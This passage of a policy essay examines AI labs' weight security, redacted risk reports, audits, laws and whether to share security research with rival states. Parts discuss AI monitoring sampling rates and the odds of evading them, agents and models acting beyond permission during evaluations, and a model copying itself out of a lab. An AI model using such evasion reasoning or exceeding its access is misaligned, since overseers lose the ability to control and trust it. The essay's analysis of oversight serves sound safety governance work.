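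The same page records that on 14 May 2025 Anthropic widened the group of insiders it did not claim to stop, from highly sophisticated ones working for a state to all sophisticated ones. It activated its ASL-3 protections eight days later. Because Anthropic publishes a log of its changes, outsiders can see that it made the target easier shortly before meeting it.

### Inside one risk report

Since February 2026, Anthropic has also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing its models' dangers and its defenses. The second came out in August and ran to 186 pages. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, lists the ten controls on model weights. They include egress limits, two-person approval, hardware security keys, a ban on unapproved software, and a rule that staff with powerful cloud accounts must log in again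 every hour. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls, but it redacted the caveats and did not reveal which controls they concern.

The names of the controls would be of little use to a thief, because most of them would appear in any security textbook. The caveats probably describe exceptions, such as a system that two-person approval doesn't yet cover. A thief would most like to know about these exceptions, and so would a regulator, because a control with a large enough exception may protect nothing. Anthropic's choice is defensible on security grounds, but it means the public knows that the controls exist and can't judge whether they work.

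Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic is surprisingly open about how it uses AI models to monitor what its staff and AI agents do on internal systems. The monitors review 25 percent of the most consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 percent of some other internal traffic. If the sampling is random and the monitors recognise every harmful request they review, someone who sent ten harmful requests through the traffic sampled at 25 percent would have about a 6 percent chance of escaping notice. Someone who sent a hundred through the traffic sampled at 0.2 percent would have about an 82 percent chance.

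A disloyal employee can therefore work out from the published rates which channel to use. Hiding the rates would not have helped much, because Anthropic's policy is to share the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, and a secret known to that many people is unlikely to last. Sharing the reports widely lets employees object if the public version misleads, but it also makes leaks more likely. Anthropic can avoid this trade-off only by raising the sampling rates.

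Anthropic withheld the simple ways to switch the monitoring off. It wanted to keep them out of search engines and out of training data, where a future model might learn how to evade its own monitors.

The report also explains part of what appears to be the Mythos Preview break-in of April 2026. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an access key, which gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. By this account, they got in with the key rather than by guessing an address. Anthropic says it contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it and that nobody reached the weights.

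A longer failure, unrelated to theft, shows the risk of trusting a list of controls. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters did not cover traffic from its contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. The setting that turned them off also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no evidence of concerning misuse. For eleven months, the company's public description of its safeguards was wrong, its own staff had not noticed, and no outsider could have found out.

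### Fewer promises and more facts

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks to measure how much they commit companies to do. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so much of what is missing from one company's framework already appears in another's.

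Much of the lost score came from vague wording. Companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause, or would act "as appropriate", and often did not name who would decide. They promised to develop protections without specifying them. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

The low scores don't prove that security was poor, because Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, which they warned may differ from what the companies do. A lab with an excellent but undisclosed control gets the same score as a lab without that control. The benchmark was also their own organisation's idea of good risk management, and they acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young industry.

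Anthropic, the highest scorer, has since rewritten its framework. The old version committed the company to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves many specific goals into a public roadmap. Anthropic says those goals are not hard commitments, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI.

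The roadmap is still informative. In May 2026, Anthropic used it to report doubts that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, the company had built a prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, though the prototype lacked matching physical security. Anthropic redacts parts of the roadmap, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections, but gives all full-time employees the complete text.

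Anthropic thus promises less than it did but discloses more. Outsiders learn more as a result, but they have fewer promises to hold the company to, and its reports cover only what it chooses to include. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of such reports but changed his mind after reading the August one, because it contained alarming facts that Anthropic didn't have to disclose. His approval depends on the company not silently omitting the worst of it. Anthropic has since said it will set criteria in advance for which findings about its models' behaviour it publishes and when. That would make omissions easier to spot, provided the criteria are public.

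### What the law lets a lab leave out

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework that includes how they secure unreleased model weights. They may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could therefore compare the two versions later, but the law doesn't require any official to read the full one when the redacted one is published.

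SB 53 may also reward vagueness. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A breach of "appropriate access controls" is hard to prove, whereas a single exception breaks a promise that "two people approve every access". Anthropic addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so its more ambitious goals don't carry the risk of a fine.

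New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows redactions on much the same grounds. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, who must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, regulators receive more information than the public. Companies can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their full framework, and a report on each model that they may redact only where national security law requires it. They publish summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and can remove anything that would make their protections less effective or reveal sensitive commercial information. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

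A signatory must report a serious security breach, including the theft of model weights, to the AI Office within five days, but California's incident category for stolen weights covers only thefts that lead to death or injury. A lab could lose its best model to a foreign intelligence service and not have to report it to the state under that category, because the harm might come years later or be impossible to trace.

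### How much silence tells an outsider

RAND's researchers accept that labs hold information they can't responsibly publish, but they warn against leaving the judgment entirely to the labs. The difficulty is one of evidence. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a probability $s$ that a lab's defenses are sound. Some piece of evidence turns up with probability $a$ if they are sound and $b$ if they aren't. The outsider should then believe that the defenses are sound with probability

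$$\frac{s\,a}{s\,a + (1-s)\,b}.$$

Suppose an outsider thinks a lab is as likely to be sound as not, so that $s$ is 0.5. If 80 percent of sound labs and all unsound labs withhold the details of their controls, silence lowers the probability that the lab is sound only from 50 to 44 percent. Silence is therefore weak evidence of a problem, and a lab can honestly say that it proves nothing.

Suppose an auditor examines a lab's defenses and announces only whether they pass. To take hypothetical numbers, if the auditor passes 95 percent of sound labs and 20 percent of unsound ones, a pass raises the probability that a lab is sound from 50 to 83 percent. If the auditor passes 60 percent of unsound labs, a pass raises it to only 61 percent. The public can thus learn a good deal without seeing any secrets, but it has to know how strict the auditor is, which means knowing who chose the auditor, what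 the auditor tested, and whether any lab ever fails.

The main ways of checking a lab differ in who sees the secret parts and what reaches the public.

| Check | Who sees the secret parts | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Review of a risk report | Reviewers who receive the full text | Their published opinion, including on the redactions |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside the lab | Depends on their right to publish |
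| Independent audit | An auditor, usually one the lab pays | Sometimes only that an audit took place |
| Invited testing | Testers under confidentiality agreements | What the lab and testers agree to release |
| Bug bounty | Nobody, since hunters attack the public product | Usually little, unless the lab reports the results |
| Government inspection | Inspectors | Summaries and penalties |

Remote attestation would let outsiders do some checking for themselves, but it can prove only which software a machine is running.

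### Readers of the full text

Outside review of redactions began with a pilot risk report, for which Anthropic (2025) gave the redacted passages to METR and to an internal team assigned to challenge the report, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. Under the current policy, which makes this a formal procedure, reviewers receive everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons. They have 30 days to publish their views on the company's reasoning, on whether its stated grounds for the redactions are sound, and on whether any redacted passage matters to a point on which they disagree. They may criticise freely as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

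External review answers the main objection to secrecy rather well, since the public hears from someone who has read the hidden part and has no financial interest in the company. But Anthropic requires such a review only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully assess its conclusions. The company's executives, board and trustees judge whether the redactions are that heavy. The trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, can also ask for a review in other cases. Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, lists one appendix in its table of contents only as "[Appendix redacted]", so a reader can't even tell its subject.

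Even a reviewer who reads a lab's complete document can't learn from it what the lab itself doesn't know. In August 2026 Anthropic described an AI agent that had deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. The company believes the agent made a mistake while trying to delete its own jobs, but can't confirm this because the monitoring didn't cover the AI use of the employee involved.

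Embedded evaluators might be able to check what labs don't disclose, because they would work inside the lab and could ask to see the systems themselves. Anthropic committed to the idea in September 2026, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic says these evaluators will have deeper access to models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support them, covering who pays them, what they may see and how they stay independent.

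The evidence on outside checks comes from one small trial. In February and March 2026, a METR staff member who knew the system's design spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and, according to rud.is, found several vulnerabilities that were new to the company. Anderson's remarks about fresh testers would predict this result. Anthropic has fixed some of the vulnerabilities, but the public was not told what they were.

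An embedded evaluator is another person a spy could bribe, and may come to depend on the lab's goodwill. Limiting evaluators' access to the parts they are examining would reduce the first risk. The second depends on whether evaluators have the right to publish, because if the lab can veto what they write, outsiders still have to trust the lab.

### Auditors

Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether the results were good. Illinois has taken up independent audits in its SB 315. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as self-policing.

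An auditor under such an accord could read the network map and the redacted caveats and test whether two-person approval works. Whether the audit reassures anyone else depends on details that a short voluntary agreement can easily leave vague. If each company picks and pays its auditor and may keep the findings private, outsiders can't estimate how often a weak lab would pass. Publishing the scope of the audit and the number of serious findings still open would help, without showing a thief where the weaknesses are.

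Security certificates can mislead. Members of the payment card industry must pass security scans, but researchers who tested the scanning tools found that some did not reliably detect known weaknesses, so companies with serious unrepaired flaws received certificates. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study of how American industries enforce security rules, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) give this as one reason that an overseer needs technical skill as well as authority.

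### Testers and bounty hunters

Testing produces better evidence than reading, because a break-in either works or it doesn't, but tests run by outsiders can also go wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The models were running without their usual safeguards, and an outside company had misconfigured the test environment, which let the models reach the internet. Anthropic has since set requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models in this way.

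Another case shows the value of testers who can publish independently. In late July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran one security challenge 122 times on several models, and in ten runs a model took action against real targets online. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access. It published the incident itself, and Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts when its own report came out in August. The public learned of the problem before the lab had investigated it, which would have been unlikely if the testers had needed the lab's permission to publish.

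Those tests covered how models behave. To test its weight security in a comparable way, a lab would have to invite professionals to try to steal a worthless file from its real network. Anthropic's plans from 2024 include outside testers who simulate insiders and corrupted suppliers. The full results would be among the lab's most sensitive documents, but it could safely announce afterwards whether the testers had reached the file.

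In a bug bounty, by contrast, a lab pays strangers to find flaws without giving them any secrets, so bounties suit systems that strangers can already reach. Anthropic has run bounties on the filters that stop its models from assisting with biological weapons, and recently compared the bounty hunters with its own automated system. Between April and September 2026, both tried to get past three generations of filters with the same eight questions. Across the 24 combinations of filter generation and question, the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in the other. It took one or two days each time, compared with weeks or months for the bounty.

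If that result holds up, a lab may soon find more flaws with its own automated tools than by paying outside bounty hunters. Anthropic designed and judged the comparison, and has promised a fuller account. When a bounty hunter finds a flaw, someone outside the lab knows it exists, whatever the company announces. A lab that finds its own flaws can keep the whole list private, so automation could improve its defenses while leaving outsiders with less evidence about them.

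### Inspectors at nuclear and chemical plants

Other industries have long had to prove to a regulator that they can protect something dangerous, without publishing their methods. In the United States, nuclear power plants report security events and performance measures to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which concentrates its inspections on plants with repeated or serious problems. Its inspectors also see the guards' plans. The law requires the commission to stage mock attacks on the plants at least once every three years. It reports the results to Congress in a classified version and a public one, which shows how the plants did as a group.

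Chemical plants followed a looser model. The government set 18 security goals, such as deterring theft and controlling access. Each high-risk site chose how to meet them and wrote a security plan, which officials reviewed. Mitch and colleagues think such goals suit industries whose sites vary widely and encourage companies to think about security instead of just following a checklist. The goals also let companies spend too little, so someone competent has to read the plans.

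The chemical programme also shows how such a system can decay. When government auditors examined it, officials had not updated its computer security guidance for more than a decade. Its legal authority expired in 2023, so the agency in charge can no longer enforce the rules. An AI regulator that updated its guidance as rarely would be judging security plans against threats from several generations of models ago.

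Mitch and colleagues argue most firmly against self-certification. The American health department at first relied mainly on hospitals and insurers to assess how well they protected patient records. When it audited a sample, it found widespread violations, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards. The defense department let contractors vouch for their own computer security until audits in 2019 found missing login protections and poor handling of sensitive files. It now requires many of them to pass an independent assessment.

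Many of those organisations were small and had few security staff. The leading AI labs are rich and have a strong commercial interest in keeping their models, so they might certify themselves more accurately. But they still need someone to test whether their controls are on. Anthropic, which discloses more than most, ran for eleven months with a safeguard off and did not know it.

Mitch and colleagues describe a strict regime for AI in which a new government institute would approve the security plans of high-risk developers, inspect them in person, run its own simulated attacks and protect whistleblowers. It could fine a company, suspend its operations or name it publicly. They expect this regime to produce the strongest security at the highest cost, and an industry-run certificate to be cheaper but weaker. A small team could inspect every frontier developer because there are so few, whereas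 the health department oversees a million or more organisations. It may be harder to find inspectors who understand AI infrastructure and won't soon leave to work for the labs.

Mitch and colleagues could not establish which regime protects best, because they found too little public data on how secure the regulated companies are. They interviewed 17 people, few of them current employees of AI labs. Inspectors may know how secure the plants are, but the secrecy that protects the plants also prevents researchers from checking whether the inspections work.

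## Would sharing weight-security research with rival states weaken it?

Kerckhoffs wanted a method that neighbouring countries could copy without harming France. He didn't consider whether France would suffer if those neighbours then protected their own dispatches better, leaving French codebreakers with less to read. A government deciding whether its AI labs should share security research has to consider both effects, because a rival state may try to steal weights and also has its own labs with dangerous models.

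Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a rival that knows the design of a sound defense still can't steal the weights. The principle doesn't settle whether a country should want its rival's weights to be well guarded.

### Four things a country could share

Research on weight security ranges from textbook rules to the settings of one lab's alarms, and sharing has different effects at each level.

| What a country shares | Example | Use to a rival as a thief | Use to a rival as a defender |
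|---|---|---|---|
| General principles | Require two people to approve access | Almost none | Small, since textbooks contain them |
| Reference designs | A worked plan for a network that never releases the weight file | Some, if labs copied a flaw in the plan | Large |
| Working tools | Software that enforces an egress limit | A copy to practise on | Large, if the rival trusts the tool |
| One lab's configuration | Network map, alarm thresholds, exceptions | Very large | Almost none |

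One lab's configuration is the easiest case for secrecy. By the four-question test, it would stay useful to a thief for years because the lab can replace it only slowly, and it wouldn't help a rival's engineers because their network is different. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) favour some cooperation on weight security in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, but they assume that each developer's specific measures must stay confidential.

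Sharing general principles with rival states hardly matters any more, because they are already public. Much of the design work is public too, including the draft SL5 Standard, and ideas already cross borders in both directions. For example, the draft cites Ascend-CC, a design for the AI chips of the Chinese company Huawei.

The disagreement is therefore about new reference designs and tools. Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to fund both as open-source software that lets a lab's staff use and adjust a model without being able to copy it. He suggests worked examples for particular chips, which each lab could adapt. He wants to spare companies the cost of solving the same problems separately. He doesn't discuss whether Chinese labs should benefit, but they could download open-source software like anyone else.

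If labs in both countries ran the same tool, a government whose spies found a flaw in it could report the flaw, which would protect its own labs, or keep it for spying and leave them exposed. The United States has a formal process for such decisions and published its rules in 2017. A shared tool gives each government some reason to report the flaw, although it could also quietly fix its own labs' copies and keep using the flaw against everyone else.

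### Why help a rival guard its models?

A rival's weights can also end up with someone more dangerous than the rival. If a criminal group stole a Chinese model that could find software flaws as well as Mythos Preview does, its targets would include American hospitals and companies. Brundage points out that countries with better controls on nuclear weapons help others secure their stockpiles, because almost nobody gains from unsecured weapons. The United States and Russia worked closely on this as the Soviet Union collapsed.

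Limits on outgoing data may also stop a model from copying itself out of a lab, an escape that would endanger people in every country. Bucknall and colleagues give the related example of a state sharing a reliable way to stop an AI system from replicating or improving itself without human approval, provided that the method reveals nothing sensitive.

Suppose that sharing a security design with a rival state cuts the yearly chance that a third party steals the rival's model from 10 percent to 6 percent, and that such a theft would do the sharing country half as much harm as the loss of a comparable model of its own. The cut of four percentage points is then worth as much to that country as a two-point cut in the risk to its own model. Sharing is worthwhile unless it raises that risk by more than two points, and sharing a sound design should raise it by very little.

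The benefit disappears if the rival's labs don't use the design. They may find it too slow, as American labs often do, or they may not want to keep their weights private. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, so better security would not have kept them from criminals. Sharing can reduce risk only from models that a rival's developers want to keep private.

### Publishing is safer than a private handover

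If a government decides to help a rival, Anderson's model suggests that doing so privately is usually a mistake. In the earlier example, a design that the lab kept secret and then leaked was much easier to attack than one it had published from the start. A private handover leaves the lab in the same position as a leak would, because a very capable attacker has the plans and most of the people who might report a flaw don't.

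The rival might report flaws itself, especially those that endangered its own labs, but others could not tell which flaws it had kept secret. If a reference design is safe enough to give to a foreign intelligence service, it is normally safe enough to publish, and publishing it may attract people who want its flaws fixed.

The exception is information that would help weaker attackers much more than it would help the rival. Suppose researchers found a cheap attack on a chip that labs in both countries use, and the maker needed a year to fix it. The rival's spies might well know about the attack already, while most criminals would not. Telling the rival's government privately would let it protect its labs in the meantime. Software companies share vulnerabilities under embargo in a similar way, but here the rival may also be planning to steal the other country's weights.

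### What a rival could learn

Good security research describes what it can't yet do. The SL5 draft, for instance, states that it has no full answer to composition attacks or corrupted training data. A rival state can use these admissions as a list of targets. It could probably discover the gaps by studying chips it can buy, but the list saves time and suggests that the labs have no private solution. It also shows chip makers and academics what to work on, so the harm depends on how quickly they can close the gaps, and new chips take years to develop.

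Joint projects reveal more than publications do. A lab can check a paper before releasing it, but it can't check every question its engineers ask in a meeting. An engineer who keeps asking about one kind of network traffic may reveal that the lab can't monitor it. Foreign partners would also have regular chances to steer conversations toward sensitive information, a technique called elicitation that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn about.

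Another objection is that people who learn to protect weights also learn how to steal them. Research on forged attestation reports, for instance, also shows how to forge them. A leading state that is already ahead of public research would learn little from such papers, but a smaller state or a criminal group would learn much more. That is a reason to be careful about what anyone publishes, but not a reason to single out the main rival.

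The most serious objection to sharing this research is that it would make a rival's labs harder to spy on. Governments have worked hard to keep other countries' defenses weak. In 2020 the Washington Post reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in 1970. For decades the company sold rigged machines to more than 100 governments, whose messages the owners could then read. A government that wants this kind of access won't give its main competitor a secure design.

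Kerckhoffs's principle makes this objection stronger. The better a design resists attackers who know how it works, the harder it is for the country that shared it to break into the labs of a rival that adopts it. That country may lose both warning that its rival is close to a dangerous capability and a means of sabotage. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter one another from racing to build superintelligence by threatening to disable each other's projects. Labs that resisted intruders well would weaken that threat.

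How much intelligence a country would lose by sharing its defenses with a rival depends on which ones it shares. Egress limits and keys held in hardware protect the weight file, but they do little to hide how many chips the rival has, how much electricity it uses or what its released models can do. Much of that information is available from satellites, trade records and ordinary use of the models. Soundproofed rooms and strict compartments hide the research itself, so a country would lose more intelligence by sharing those methods. Rivals can also agree to allow some monitoring. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites that each used to check on the other.

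### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

The closest precedent for sharing security technology with a rival is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons stationed with NATO forces in Europe, partly to ensure that nobody there could use the weapons without his approval.

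According to Bucknall and colleagues, who draw on a study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, the United States shared basic designs for weapon locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Some of the disclosure was public. In December 1962, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a speech at an arms control conference in Michigan, hoping Soviet officials would take notice. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have hit the United States or its allies, so Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had locks too.

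The United States kept the codes secret, along with the details of how a lock connected to the warhead's circuits. In Kerckhoffs's terms, it shared the general design and kept the key secret. Bucknall and colleagues explain that this was possible because the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

Engineers built later locks deep into the warhead so that a thief couldn't bypass them by rewiring. Explaining how these locks worked would therefore have meant explaining part of the warhead. When China asked for help in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused, reportedly because helping would have revealed too much about American weapons.

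The United States didn't share the locks with Pakistan either, even though Pakistan was a partner. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Bush administration had considered sharing them after the September 2001 attacks but decided that the law forbade it. The administration spent almost $100 million on other help, such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and training. Pakistani officials suspected that American locks might contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told the newspaper that the legal objection was nonsense and that any country with nuclear weapons should get this help.

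The United States told its main enemy about the locks and later refused to tell a partner. Friendship mattered less than how much an explanation of the lock would reveal about the weapon. By that test, a lab can safely explain much of its weight security, because describing an egress limit or a key split between two people reveals nothing about the model. An interface that accepts only approved operations is more like the later locks, because a complete list of the operations would show a competitor a good deal about how the lab trains its models. A shared version should therefore use a generic model and generic operations.

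The precedent is less useful for judging the effect on intelligence gathering. A lock on a Soviet missile didn't prevent the CIA from counting missiles, so the United States gave up very little by encouraging the locks. Better security in a Chinese lab, however, might deprive American intelligence of access it has now.

Having a lock also did not ensure that anyone used it properly. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed in 2004 that the US Air Force had for years set the unlocking codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied it. If Blair was right, the country that invented the locks undermined one of its own systems for speed, and a rival's AI labs would be tempted to make a similar trade.

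### Where security falls among the areas for cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues wanted to know which parts of AI safety research rivals could work on together at an acceptable risk. They asked whether cooperation in an area could:

- advance potentially harmful AI capabilities around the world;
- improve a rival's strategic capabilities more than one's own;
- expose sensitive information about other important technology;
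- give a partner an opening to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in shared software.

They applied these tests to four areas that people had already proposed for cooperation.

| Area | Example | Main concerns | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors might see a data centre's security systems, and a partner might plant a backdoor | Less challenging |
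| Protocols and best practices | Safety frameworks and standards for securing weights | States may promote standards that favour their own companies | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | A partner might misuse it or tamper with it | More challenging |
| Evaluation | Tests for dangerous abilities | Ways of drawing out a model's full ability could improve a rival's models | More challenging |

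Bucknall and colleagues classify weight security as a matter of protocols and suggest three joint projects: cryptographic methods for very large weight files, ways for outsiders to confirm that a lab's security is adequate without seeing the weights, and a common specification for the hardware that holds keys. Countries have long agreed on encryption standards through bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization while keeping their own implementations secure. Bucknall and colleagues add that partners should share only high-level protocols and standards and avoid revealing weaknesses in existing systems.

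Bucknall and colleagues' low rating of the risk may not apply to all three projects. They argue that writing protocols is fairly safe because it standardizes what every party already knows. The common specification for key hardware closely fits this reasoning, but the other two projects fit it less well. Inventing new cryptography for weights would produce new knowledge, and confirming a lab's security is a form of verification, where Bucknall and colleagues worry about what inspectors could see.

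Confirming a rival's security would also be technically difficult. Remote attestation would be hard to trust because the rival would keep the servers in its own buildings, with unlimited time to open them, and attackers with physical access have already forged attestation reports. Inspectors would need either tamper-resistant equipment that both sides trusted or regular visits, and each visit would reveal some of the building's defenses.

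Encryption standards have also involved a betrayal of trust. In 2006 the US standards agency NIST approved a random-number generator that the National Security Agency had promoted. The next year two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen certain constants in it might be able to predict its output, and therefore the keys made from it. NIST withdrew it in 2014, after Snowden's documents had strengthened suspicion that the NSA could do this. When the NSA later proposed two new ciphers as international standards, delegates from several countries friendly to the United States objected, and the standards body dropped the proposal in 2018.

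Researchers could spot the suspicious generator because its design was public. Bucknall and colleagues likewise suggest that partners develop verification tools as open-source software, with large rewards for finding backdoors. Publishing designs would also help with the kind of suspicion Pakistan had about American locks, since a country could then build the equipment itself.

The ratings are the researchers' own judgments from April 2025. The researchers did not compare the benefits of working in each area or test any actual project. But researchers in the two countries already work together. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the country whose scientists most often write AI safety papers with Americans, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

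### The dialogue announced in September 2026

Officials have been more cautious than researchers. At the end of a summit in Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments said they would hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Before the summit, President Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

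On 10 November, before a further meeting planned for Shenzhen later that month, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He didn't mention the security of weights. Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluation, which includes such testing, one of the harder areas for rivals to cooperate on, though they think tests of less sensitive abilities, such as whether a model produces false or biased content, carry little risk.

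Several specialists expect the talks to stay narrow. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country is a likely reason to use the channel. Each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides protect the sensitive information shared through it.

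If criminals stole a model's weights, the government would have good reason to use the channel, because the other country might soon be attacked with the stolen model. But giving the warning would be awkward, because the government would be admitting that its lab had failed, possibly to the state it suspected of the theft. The government might not even know about the theft, because the lab may have had no legal duty to report it. If it did know, it could still send a useful warning that named the model and described what it could do, without explaining how the thief got in.
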